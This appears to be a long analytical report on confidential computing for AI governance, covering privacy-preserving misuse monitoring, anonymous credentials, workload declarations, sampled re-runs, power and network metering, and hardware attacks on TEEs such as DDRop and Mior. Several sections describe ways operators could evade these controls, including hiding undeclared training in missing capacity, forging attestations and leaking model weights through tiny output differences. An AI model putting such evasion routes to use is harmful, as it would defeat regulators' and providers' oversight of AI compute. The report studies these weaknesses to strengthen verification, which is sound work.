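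Clio can show analysts things they didn't know to look for, which a fixed list of labels can't do. But it protects privacy mainly by having one model remove details and another check the result, so it offers no mathematical guarantee. Anthropic also lets a small number of authorized staff trace safety-related results back to individual accounts. This is sensible for catching spammers, but it means Clio isn't really anonymous when used for safety.

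*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Google Research, 2025) describes a system that goes further. A phone encrypts the data and releases it only to published code running in a TEE. An open-weight model there assigns each item to a category, and only the category counts, with noise added, leave the TEE. Google has used the system to learn what people record with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones.

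The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 1, including one person can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. When each person adds at most one to the counts, a program can achieve this by adding random noise that typically moves each count by one or two. That noise would barely affect a count of 500 people but would obscure a count of one.

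*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, applied differential privacy to chatbot conversations. It groups conversations as Clio does, but adds noise to the groups and describes them with keywords that many conversations share. It still produced meaningful summaries, and it was better than a version modeled on Clio without the noise at resisting an attempt to work out whose conversations were in the data.

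Differential privacy conflicts directly with abuse monitoring because it prevents results from exposing any one person, including an attacker. Aggregate analysis could show a provider that 500 people had begun asking about a new kind of fraud, which would help it decide which classifier to build next. But the analysis couldn't identify which users to ban, and it would almost certainly miss a government hacking team with three accounts.

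### One attacker, several customers

Comparing records across one company's accounts should be straightforward, because the company's storage holds all its employees' records. Comparing them is much harder when an attacker uses several companies' accounts, as the hacktivist did with stolen keys in spring 2026.

A monitoring program could read each customer's records in turn and store what the attacks had in common, such as the name of a target. OpenAI says it wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, so it may intend something like this. But a bank may not want even a fragment of its data compared with another bank's. Neither company has said whether its system makes such comparisons.

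Cloud arrangements divide the evidence further. If the hacktivist's keys belonged to customers of Anthropic, Amazon and Google, three separately operated systems would each process part of the campaign. Anthropic couldn't use the conversations to connect the parts, because those on Amazon's and Google's systems stay in those companies' environments.

Providers could compare labels instead, but labels alone are a weak signal. In the earlier example, the provider gets about 1,400 false alarms a day. That number would vary by roughly 38 by chance alone, so 30 real alerts from 30 stolen keys wouldn't make the day look unusual. The provider would need something else to connect them, such as a shared network address or a kind of attack so rare that 30 alerts in a day would stand out.

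### Limits and bans without names

Private inference can also hide which account sent a request, for example by routing it through a relay. The provider then needs another way to limit how many requests one person can send. It can do this with anonymous credentials, which are digital tokens that prove a person has permission to use a service without revealing who that person is.

A common version uses a blind signature. The user chooses a random token m and multiplies it by a disguise made from another random number, r. The provider signs the disguised token with its secret key d, and the user removes the disguise. All of the arithmetic is modulo a large public number, and e is the provider's public key:

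1. The user sends m × r^e.
2. The provider returns (m × r^e)^d, which equals m^d × r.
3. The user divides by r and keeps m^d, a valid signature on m.

The provider can later confirm that it signed m, but it can't tell for whom because it didn't see m when signing. Practical systems add steps to prevent forgery. If the provider signs 1,000 tokens a day for each verified customer and accepts each token only once, each daily allowance covers at most 1,000 requests. Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute to check that a request comes from an eligible user. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, has used a similar system, Privacy Pass, so that honest users don't have to prove repeatedly that they are human.

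Banning someone is harder, because the provider doesn't know who used the bad token. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au, Kapadia and colleagues, 2007) solves this. Each session leaves behind a ticket computed from the user's secret. The provider can add a ticket to a banned list, and every user must then prove at login that their secret produced none of the tickets on it. Banned users can't produce this proof, so they can't get in, and the provider never learns who they are because the proof reveals nothing else about the secret. But the work grows with the list, so 10,000 banned tickets would mean 10,000 small proofs at every login.

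Schlesinger and Katz (2025) proposed anonymous credit tokens, which hold a balance that a server can reduce or refund without learning whose it is. A provider could use them to limit how many suspicious requests each customer can make. Suppose each customer starts with 20 credits and spends one on each request, and the classifier inside the TEE refunds the credit unless it flags the request. With the error rates from the earlier example, an attacker who sent only malicious requests would run out of credits after about 22 requests, while an honest customer would run out after about 20,000.

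That is an impressive difference for a system that reveals nothing to the provider about either customer. But the attacker can start again with another account, so the scheme is only as strong as the identity check that limits how many accounts a person can get. It would also shut out the security company within days, because that company triggers fifty false alarms a week.

The greater drawback is that anonymous tokens prevent a provider from linking requests, which is the purpose of keeping records across sessions. The provider could stop an attacker who repeatedly set off the classifier, but not one whose requests looked harmless individually. It also couldn't tell the police who had been using the service. Anonymous credentials therefore work well against spam and excessive use but poorly against serious crime.

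### Appealing against a label

If OpenAI acts on an alert by mistake, the customer can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant conversations. OpenAI presents sharing them as the customer's choice, which is better for privacy than letting its staff look first. But OpenAI then has to judge the appeal on evidence the customer selected, and a dishonest customer could leave out or edit the worst prompts.

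A standard cryptographic technique could prevent that. When the program raised an alert, it would combine the flagged text with a random number, compute a hash, and send the hash to the provider with the label. The customer would keep the text and the random number. The provider could learn nothing useful from the hash alone. If the customer appealed, they would hand over the text and the number, and the provider could recompute the hash to detect any change. The hash would have to cover the whole series of requests, or the customer could show only the harmless requests.

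Facebook has used a related method, called message franking, in encrypted chats. It lets someone who reports an abusive message prove what the sender wrote, even though Facebook couldn't read the message in transit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it will do anything similar. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

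Individual users may find it harder to appeal than companies do. Under EFS, an alert triggered by an employee's use goes to the employer, who may have no particular interest in investigating it carefully. Someone using a product built on a model may have to ask the product's maker to appeal, and that company may never have kept the conversation.

Some honest customers aren't free to show their records. A law firm defending an accused hacker might set off the hacking classifier while studying the evidence. Its staff could see at once that the alert was false, but they couldn't send OpenAI the conversation without the client's permission, because it would contain privileged material.

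## Can customers prove what they run without revealing it?

When a customer runs its own software on confidential rented chips, the compute provider can see only billing data and some outside measurements. But the hardware that hides a job can also sign statements about it. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that customers could use confidential computing to prove specific facts about a job, either to the compute provider or directly to a regulator. For example, a customer could prove that its chips ran "inference on an approved model" without revealing the prompts or answers.

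### How a declaration works

Suppose a hospital rents chips to run an open-weight model on patient records, and the provider wants to know only whether the model is on an approved list. The hospital declares each job. In Gloria Z's version, a declaration states that a server ran model M on data X at a given time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the raw data. The hashes commit the hospital to that data without revealing it.

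The hospital should not be the one to hash the model, because it could then run one model and declare another. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights and signs the result together with a single-use number, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. The TEE commits to each input in the same way.

Hashing hides long texts well, but an outsider can recover very short ones by hashing guesses until one matches. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that one fast hashing chip could recover any meaningful text of up to six tokens within a month. Hashing longer passages, or adding a secret random number before hashing, prevents this.

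The provider learns through attestation which program produced the declaration. That program checks whether the model's hash is on the approved list and releases a yes or no. The provider has to review the program but never needs the patient records.

The declarations then go into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such logs usually combine hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four records with hashes A, B, C and D:

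root = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D))

Changing any record changes the root, so a provider that keeps the root can detect tampering without storing the records. The hospital can prove that one record is among a million by supplying only about 20 hashes. The hospital could still show different logs to the provider and a regulator, or restore an old copy to drop recent entries, so both have to keep past roots and compare them with each other's. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a related prototype that logs an investigation report before the provider receives it. In a test, the user and the provider retrieved identical reports.

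Finally, the checker picks past declarations at random and has those jobs run again inside a TEE, which reports only whether the results match. The chance of catching at least one false declaration is:

1 − (1 − share of declarations that are false)^(number of checks)

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, there is a 96% chance of exposing it, however many records there are. Such checks catch frequent misreporting with little effort, but they are unlikely to catch a single false declaration. If one declaration in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and that declaration could hide a dangerous retraining run.

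### Why an honest re-run may not match

Chips round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a language model, a tiny difference can change the next word, and then everything after it. A re-run can therefore fail to match the original output even when the customer was honest.

A checker that tolerates small differences lets a cheat hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can be hidden this way. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 megabits a second inside ordinary-looking answers, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

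Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that checkers mostly don't need this tolerance. Using unmodified software, Cankaya got results that matched to the last bit as long as the re-run used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Results did not match exactly for a few compressed-model programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

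Cankaya also exactly reproduced the results of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so a checker would not need the same chips as the operator. This method can work only for small samples. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite an expert who estimates that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them.

Training is harder to check. A developer can save copies of the model during training, and the checker can re-run the stretch between two of them. But Baker and colleagues describe ways to fake such a record, such as splicing together pieces of different training runs or submitting "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values. Requiring the developer to start from random weights and use the data in a random order defeats many of these tricks. However, researchers have tested the defenses only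 in a few experiments, and a fixed random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it trains.

### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Gloria Z sets three tests for declarations. Accuracy means the job ran as described, with the declared model and amount of computation. Compliance, which Gloria Z calls policy-adherence, means the job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safeguards on. Completeness means the declarations account for all the computation, apart from a small, known remainder.

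Sampled re-runs test accuracy, but checking compliance requires a rule that a program can apply. Comparing a model's hash with a list is easy, but it works only for standard models. If the hospital retrains its model even slightly, the new version's hash won't be on any list. The checker would then have to test the retrained model itself, perhaps inside a TEE that releases only the score. There is some precedent for this. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

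The drug company that rented 64 chips in the earlier example is a harder case. A program that searches for medicines penalizes toxic molecules, but changing one setting to reward toxicity makes it search for poisons. A declaration that covered only the program would not show the change. It would also have to cover the settings and data, and somebody would have to write a test that recognizes dangerous settings and data. If that were possible, the provider could check whether the work was drug research.

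### The missing 1%

Completeness is the hardest test to pass, because attesting one virtual machine gives no information about others on the same hardware. Gloria Z points out that an operator could give auditors genuine signatures from one protected machine while running a second beside it with a different model or no monitoring.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and 1% of that capacity is missing from its declarations:

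undeclared speed = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second

time to reach 10^24 operations = 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z uses this example and rounds the answer to about 100 days. The total of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A real training job would take about 289 days if it used 40% of the chips' top speed. At that speed, the missing capacity could also retrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under 18 minutes. Records that are 99% complete can therefore rule out a very large secret training run for most of a year, but not thousands of small ones.

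How serious this is depends on who is checking whom. A compute provider checking a tenant controls the hypervisor, so it knows which virtual machines it started and which chips it assigned to them. It can also refuse to start any machine that doesn't attest to the agreed software. The tenant can't hide a second machine from the provider, although it can rent more chips elsewhere. A regulator inspecting a compute provider or an AI company with its own data center lacks this control, because the inspected party runs the hypervisor. Most research on completeness concerns this second situation, usually between rival governments, so its pessimistic conclusions apply less to an ordinary cloud company and its customers.

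Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose missing declarations. Each chip could keep a counter that only goes up, so a deleted declaration would leave a gap in the numbering. Chips could slow down unless the checker regularly confirmed receiving their declarations. Or the checker could add up the chip-hours in all the declarations and compare the total with the chip-hours the data center had available. An operator could inflate that total by declaring the same job twice or by padding a job's declaration with operations that never ran, so the checker can't establish that the declarations are complete without also testing whether they are accurate.

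None of these measures reveals chips that the checker doesn't know exist. To find such chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

### Proofs, chips and meters

Other techniques could replace parts of this scheme or support it. The table compares them, with costs from research published in 2025 and 2026.

| Approach | What an outsider can learn | Cost | Readiness |
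|---|---|---|---|
| Attested declarations with sampled re-runs | Which model and software produced a declared result | 1–3% of throughput for serving and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs, plus the re-runs | Hardware on sale; use for oversight needs more development |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a declared result is correct | Tens of times the original computation | Research systems for inference; only samples of training |
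| Limits built into chips | That a job had permission to run | Up to $120 billion to replace 4 million existing chips | Mostly proposals |
| Independent metering of power | Whether the chips behave as declared | A sensor for each chip or rack | Prototype on one GPU |
| Independent metering of the network | Whether the data leaving a site matches the declarations | Under 1% of a large data center's cost for storage | Design only |

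A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker's signature, but the proof takes far longer to produce than the result it confirms. In June 2026, Gloria Z put the slowdown for AI models at several orders of magnitude. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a smaller slowdown of 41 to 50 times for a 32-billion-parameter model. Proving the model's work on 4,096 tokens took one GPU 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents.

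*Sable* uses related mathematics but isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. *Sable* also requires a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. On one H100, it proves a 400.7-billion-parameter model's computation at about 111 tokens per second, but by default each proof confirms only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage.

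Few customers would prove everything at these rates. But a customer could commit to all its answers and then prove a random one in 1,000, which would add about 5% to its computing at *Sable*'s rate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computing. The customer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, and the checker asks for a sample of the values and tests whether they are consistent with each other.

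Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves training on 512-token samples for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, each sample took 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the model's weights. A single H100 could do a complete training step on 512 tokens in about a tenth of a second. Even instant proofs wouldn't establish completeness, because a proof that one job ran correctly doesn't show that the neighboring chips were idle.

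Building limits into chips comes closer to solving the problem. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs only the operations it is licensed for, so undeclared work would stop when the license ran out. But existing chips would need secure features that many lack. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

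A cheaper version puts a "guarantee processor" next to each existing chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this processor issuing receipts that record what data the chip handled and what it did with them. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the developer could declare the whole computation in advance or each operation as it happens, and the processor would recompute random portions to check the declaration. A developer might still hide computing done elsewhere, for example by disguising the results as training data.

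In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that researchers could design and test one version of workload attestation in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated workload attestation on AI chips as needing research and development. Its main objection was that trusted execution environments on GPUs didn't support jobs that use several GPUs. That objection is out of date, because Asad and Grunseid ran confidential training on eight GPUs. But they used only one machine, and the largest training runs need thousands of chips spread over many machines.

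### Checking a declaration with a meter

Declarations make outside measurements more useful. A provider that guesses the type of job from its power draw has to recognize every way a customer might disguise training. With a declaration, it only has to notice when the power draw doesn't match the declared work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a current probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 could reveal undeclared work. Kimpson fitted the detector only to readings from the declared work, which was serving a model and idling, and then ran training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with serving. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

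It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, so the true rate could be far lower or several times higher. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

The bigger weakness is the reference recording of declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the checker records, the detector learns to accept training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and the detector gave no sign of a problem. Attestation might help by letting the checker confirm which software was running during the recording.

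Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring network traffic instead. Their device would sit where a data center connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes, so that a checker could later pick any hash and demand the matching data. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, they calculate that a year of records would need about 1,260 petabytes of storage, or roughly €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

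If the traffic is encrypted, the device hashes the ciphertext and the operator keeps the keys for later checks. That suits an AI company that runs its own data center. In a cloud with thousands of encrypted tenants, each tenant holds its own keys and would have to store them and cooperate with the checks. The device also catches only results that leave the data center, and a secret job can run for months before it has any to send.

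### Who would agree to this?

Declarations could let a compute provider accept customers with sensitive data and still have some evidence of what its chips are doing. The nearest-term commercial use may be in export control. If the Chinese retailer in the earlier example could prove that its 2,000 encrypted chips were recommending shoes, the data center could keep the customer and show that the US license exemption applied. The Commerce Department would first have to accept such evidence. O'Gara and colleagues argue more broadly that reliable checks on use could reduce the need for wide export bans, which gives chip makers a reason to support the checks.

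Gloria Z hopes that ordinary demand for privacy will pay for most of the technology, since an auditor's checks are much like the ones a user's app runs before sending a prompt. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, Venice and Tinfoil among the companies that already sell TEE-based inference. But in September, two months before OpenAI began testing private inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through its model service. Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little from making its checks strong enough to stop a government determined to cheat.

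Customers would take on some risks. Every software update changes the hash, so a team that revises its code daily would need either constant approvals or one so broad that it proves little. The times and sizes of declared jobs could reveal when a company is preparing a new product. An honest company that forgot to log a batch size could fail a re-run and appear to have lied. Whoever keeps the approved list could later remove a model for political or commercial reasons, which would be especially serious if the chips enforced the list.

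A voluntary scheme would mostly attract customers with no misuse to hide, and declining to declare a job wouldn't be suspicious as long as many honest companies also declined. A provider could require declarations from customers renting its largest clusters, since there are few of them and each pays enough to justify the effort, but those who objected could move to a competitor. Covering all large clusters would therefore probably require a law, as would inspecting AI companies that own their data centers, because no provider can impose conditions on them.

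Such a law would probably exempt small jobs. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller users can work without intrusion. Someone who retrained an open-weight model on eight encrypted chips in an afternoon wouldn't have to declare anything.

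## How far can the encryption and the attestations be trusted?

A hospital that sends patient records to a private inference service relies on signed reports from the same few makes of chip as a regulator that accepts a declaration about a training run. If the reports are wrong, the hospital may expose its patients' records, and the regulator may approve a training run that skipped its safety checks.

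The attestation reports can be trusted only if the chip keeps the machine's operator out of protected memory and the keys behind its signatures stay secret. Intel, AMD or NVIDIA must also certify the signing key. Without that certificate, Gloria Z points out, a signature shows only that some key signed the hash. The measurement must cover everything that can change what the software does. The company must also publish its code, and anyone who builds that code must get the same hash, since a hash of a secret program shows only that the program hasn't changed.

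Finally, someone has to check the attestation evidence. NEAR AI (2026), which sells private inference, wrote in August that in most deployments the operator checks its own evidence and asks the customer to accept the result. The company wrote this while announcing that Intel would independently check NEAR AI's machines.

Since 2025, researchers, auditors and attackers have found failures in every one of these conditions.

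### Two breaches in November 2026

The planted-secret study exposed the first breach, at Phala, where a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. The attacker also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in development mode. A volunteer review, *Is private inference real yet?*, had found in May that every Phala model it examined ran on a developer version of the system that let the operator log in. That login was part of the measured start-up script, so the attestation reports reflected it accurately. But a customer sees only a hash, and needs another source to learn that it belongs to a version with a back door.

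In June, an attacker got past a faulty permission check in Phala's management system and copied secrets from other customers' protected machines. A customer noticed before Phala did. Phala says that the attestation chain remained intact and that the attack didn't affect customers whose encryption keys were managed through a public blockchain.

Between November 6 and 8, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI used to serve models, and ran code inside a server protected by a trusted execution environment (TEE). NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on November 8 the attacker could have observed requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Logs exposed two customers'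 API keys.

The hardware didn't fail here either. As NEAR AI explains, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected environment. Intel's independent check couldn't have helped, because the attestation correctly identified which software was running, and that software had the flaw.

An outside reviewer, teemoon, had nearly caught the problem. The company makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. It noted in August that some administrative controls had no password, and in September that only one other program stood between those controls and outside requests, but it missed the two further flaws that made the attack possible. *Is private inference real yet?* had rated NEAR AI above Phala, partly because NEAR AI publicly records every change to its software.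 Such a record makes changes harder to hide and helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the software has bugs.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness in the end-to-end encryption that the reseller Venice offers. The weakness would let an insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, read the answers.

These reviewers had a hard job and little support. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 examination of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share. He also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty program that pays people to report flaws in these systems. OpenRouter could fill part of the gap. It is adapting the planted-secret test, which doesn't require trust in attestation, to run continuously, and it will require validation before it restores any provider's zero-data-retention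 status.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's private processing system before Meta launched it. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and several would have let an attacker defeat the privacy protection while attestation still appeared valid.

One flaw was that the system loaded some of its settings after taking the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have changed what the software did without changing its hash. Another was that the measurement left out the host's description of the available hardware, which a malicious host could have falsified. The system also accepted the patch level that the firmware reported, when it should have checked it against AMD's signed certificate. Finally, the attestation reports weren't tied to a single connection, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have impersonated it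 indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed with written reasons. Trail of Bits considers the problems gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, and expects other companies to repeat them. This assessment is more encouraging about the technology than about services that no professional has examined.

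The auditors also found that outsiders would still struggle to reproduce WhatsApp's software exactly. *OpenPcc* concludes that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's, Google's or Anthropic's system from source and confirm its measurement. Apple does publish the finished programs for inspection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar obstacle at Google Cloud, which builds its firmware with proprietary tools.

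Misuse detection makes it harder to publish all the code that runs inside the TEE. If a provider publishes its safety classifier, attackers can practice evading it on their own computers. The provider could instead keep the classifier secret and publish the surrounding program, which limits what leaves the TEE to a short label. Customers could then confirm that their text stays inside, but they would have to trust the provider or an auditor about whether the classifier detects misuse.

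### Attacks on the chips

Physical attacks have become cheap. TEE.fail, presented in October 2025, used equipment costing about $1,000 to intercept a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid-looking report from a machine that has no protection.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device from $159 of parts that makes a server read old data as if it were current. An attacker needs physical access once, for the minutes it takes to install the device, and can then carry out the attack entirely from software. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption can't detect the substitution because old encrypted data still decrypts correctly and neither design checks that data is the latest version. Both omit that check so they can cover the large memory of a cloud server.

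On Intel's TDX, the DDRop team read another virtual machine's protected memory and made a rogue virtual machine of their own pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they demonstrated the memory read only in TDX's default mode. Intel offers a stronger mode that blocks tampering with other customers' machines, but it doesn't prevent the forged attestation.

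Intel and AMD responded to similar attacks in 2025 by saying that their memory encryption is not designed to stop physical tampering. Phala (2025) said much the same when TEE.fail appeared, and told customers that they remained fully protected. De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians have physical access to the servers. They add that someone could tamper with a server in transit, or a government could compel access to it.

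The vendors' position is reasonable as a description of what they sell, but it means customers also have to trust whoever guards the building. Attestation doesn't identify that party, since a genuine Intel chip can produce the same kind of report in a guarded data center or in somebody's garage. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google Cloud's attestations carried no real endorsement from Google as the operator. A scheme called Proof of Cloud tries to address this by having witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a known cloud.

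Physical access isn't always necessary, though. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that works entirely in software. A malicious host can interfere with how the chip sets up its protection, then read and change a customer's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack, which recovers customer data left behind inside AMD's processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Skyfall, unlike Mior, doesn't let the host change memory or forge reports.

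These attacks are more damaging to the case for confidential computing, because SEV-SNP is supposed to stop a dishonest host. AMD assigned Skyfall a vulnerability number, so it didn't dismiss the problem as outside what SEV-SNP is meant to protect against. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with firmware updates, and customers can refuse machines that lack them. But Skyfall worked partly because AMD's fixes for an earlier attack had gaps, so installing the latest updates doesn't guarantee that a machine is safe.

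### Leaks and false attestations

A provider can't rely on a security flaw that exposes encrypted prompts to restore its misuse detection. It has promised that it can't read the data, so exploiting the flaw would break its contracts and quite possibly the law. It would also have to explain where its evidence came from before it could report anyone to the police, and the next firmware update might end its access without warning. Thieves and intelligence services aren't bound by those contracts and can use the same flaw. The customer bears nearly all the harm of a leak.

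False attestations mainly harm people who rely on the monitoring. Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that its model runs only with a safety classifier in the same TEE. If the company can forge the measurement, its report will match the approved program even though the classifier never ran. The regulator may be worse off than if it had no report, because it has less reason to send an inspector. Re-running a random sample of jobs with the approved program could catch some forgeries if the results differ, but only among jobs the company declared.

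The danger depends on who runs the machine. A compute provider that checks a tenant's declarations is less exposed to DDRop or Mior, because the tenant can't open the server and doesn't control the host. The provider also knows which chips it owns, so it can reject a report signed with a key stolen from another machine. A dishonest tenant would need to exploit something the measurement doesn't cover, such as a setting that the approved program loads after start-up.

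When a model provider places its weights on a customer's own hardware, the customer rather than the provider controls the host and the building. The customer might use a forged attestation report to obtain the keys that decrypt the weights.

### Which opponents can present hardware stop?

The table gives a rough judgment for machines on sale in late 2026, assuming that the operator keeps them up to date.

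| Opponent | Can it read protected data? | Can it fake an attestation? | Is the hardware adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Only through mistakes, such as leaving a developer mode on | No | Yes, if customers reject badly configured machines |
| Outside intruder | Yes, through a flaw in the software inside the TEE | Unlikely | It helps, but can't make up for bad software |
| Dishonest customer on rented chips | Only its own | Only through gaps in the measurement | Yes for identifying the program, no for judging its purpose |
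| Dishonest operator or technician | Sometimes | Sometimes | Doubtful |
| State that owns the building | Probably | Probably | No |

Current hardware is well worth using for a bank or hospital worried about curious staff at its cloud provider. An administrator can easily read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but reading a properly protected one takes specialist skill and a deliberate crime. The customer's software should still refuse any machine in developer mode, and someone competent should have examined the program that runs inside the protected machine.

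Dealing with a dishonest customer on rented chips depends mostly on rules, because the hardware can usually establish which program started but not what the customer is using it for, as in the drug company example.

A dishonest operator is harder to stop because whether an attack succeeds can depend on the chip model, the latest patch and how closely guards watch the technicians. A customer can make an attack less likely by choosing a large cloud company with a reputation to lose. That is sensible, but the customer is then partly relying on trust in the operator, which attestation was meant to replace.

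A state that owns the data center could easily afford to tamper with the servers physically. At $159 each, devices for 10,000 servers would cost about $1.6 million in parts. If each took ten minutes to install, ten people could finish in about a month. The state would need far fewer devices if it wanted to misreport only one secret training run. It could also exploit flaws that researchers haven't published.

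Governments that wanted to verify a treaty would therefore need more than attestation, such as tamper-evident seals, meters that the host doesn't control, and inspectors who can examine the machines. Even then, inspectors would struggle to confirm that a finished chip contains only what its maker describes. Gloria Z considers this difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance.
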